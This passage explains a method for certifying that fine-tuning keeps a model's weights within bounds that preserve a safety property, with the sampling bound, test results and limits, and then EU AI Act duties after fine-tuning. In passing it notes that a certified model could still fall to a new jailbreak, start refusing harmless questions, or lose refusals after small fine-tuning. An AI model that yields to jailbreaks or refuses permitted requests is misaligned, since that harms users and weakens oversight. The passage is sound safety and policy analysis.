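average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ

where δ is the worst average the owner will accept. In the simplest version, T is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. To check the box, the method calculates limits on the model's output that hold for every setting of the weights inside it. Training then widens the box as far as it can without breaking the rule.

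After that, anyone can train the model on any data, as long as the weights end up in the box. If a weight has limits of 0.35 and 0.47 and training moves it to 0.52, the method sets it to 0.47. The guarantee holds whatever the new data contain, an advantage over methods that only discourage harmful changes.

The guarantee does depend on the test data, because the owner can check only a sample of inputs. For a score between 0 and 1, N test inputs and a chance β of being wrong, the calculated worst case on the sample must be no higher than

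δ − √[ln(1 ÷ β) ÷ 2N]

Suppose φ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one. Certifying a harmful compliance rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence from 1,000 requests would require a worst-case rate of 1.1% or lower on those requests. The other 3.9 percentage points allow for sampling error.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech detection and judging whether reviews in several languages were positive. It gave useful guarantees and did about as well as other ways of preserving old abilities, or better. All three are classification tasks, in which the model chooses from a short list of labels. A chat model writes hundreds of tokens, each dependent on the last, and no simple formula determines whether the result is harmful.

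Size is another obstacle, because the calculated limits become looser as a network gets deeper and wider, and the method has to allow for ever worse outcomes. The early layers can end up with almost no room to change. A box containing only the original weights is always safe but allows no update.

A certificate covers one property on one kind of input. A model certified to refuse plainly worded requests could still fail on a new jailbreak, or start refusing harmless questions. Owners can certify several properties at once, but an update must then stay where all the regions overlap, which leaves less room to learn. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the model will learn its new task.

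To apply the method to a safety prompt, the owner would have to include the prompt in the test inputs. Editing the prompt would change those inputs, so the certificate might no longer hold. In principle the method could also cover quantization, since rounding moves each weight by a small, known amount. It can't cover the change most deployers face, in which the provider replaces the model with another whose weights are far outside the box.

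### Duties after fine-tuning in the European Union

European law requires new tests after some changes to a model, though probably not after most fine-tuning. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, takes on the provider's legal duties. These include a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

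The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 treat a company that fine-tunes such a model as the provider of the new version if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification. Hardly any deployer approaches that threshold, so a company that fine-tunes a model for ordinary customer service probably has no duty under the Act to rerun its safety tests. However, computing power is a poor measure of the risk, because fine-tuning on even a small set of harmless examples can weaken refusals.
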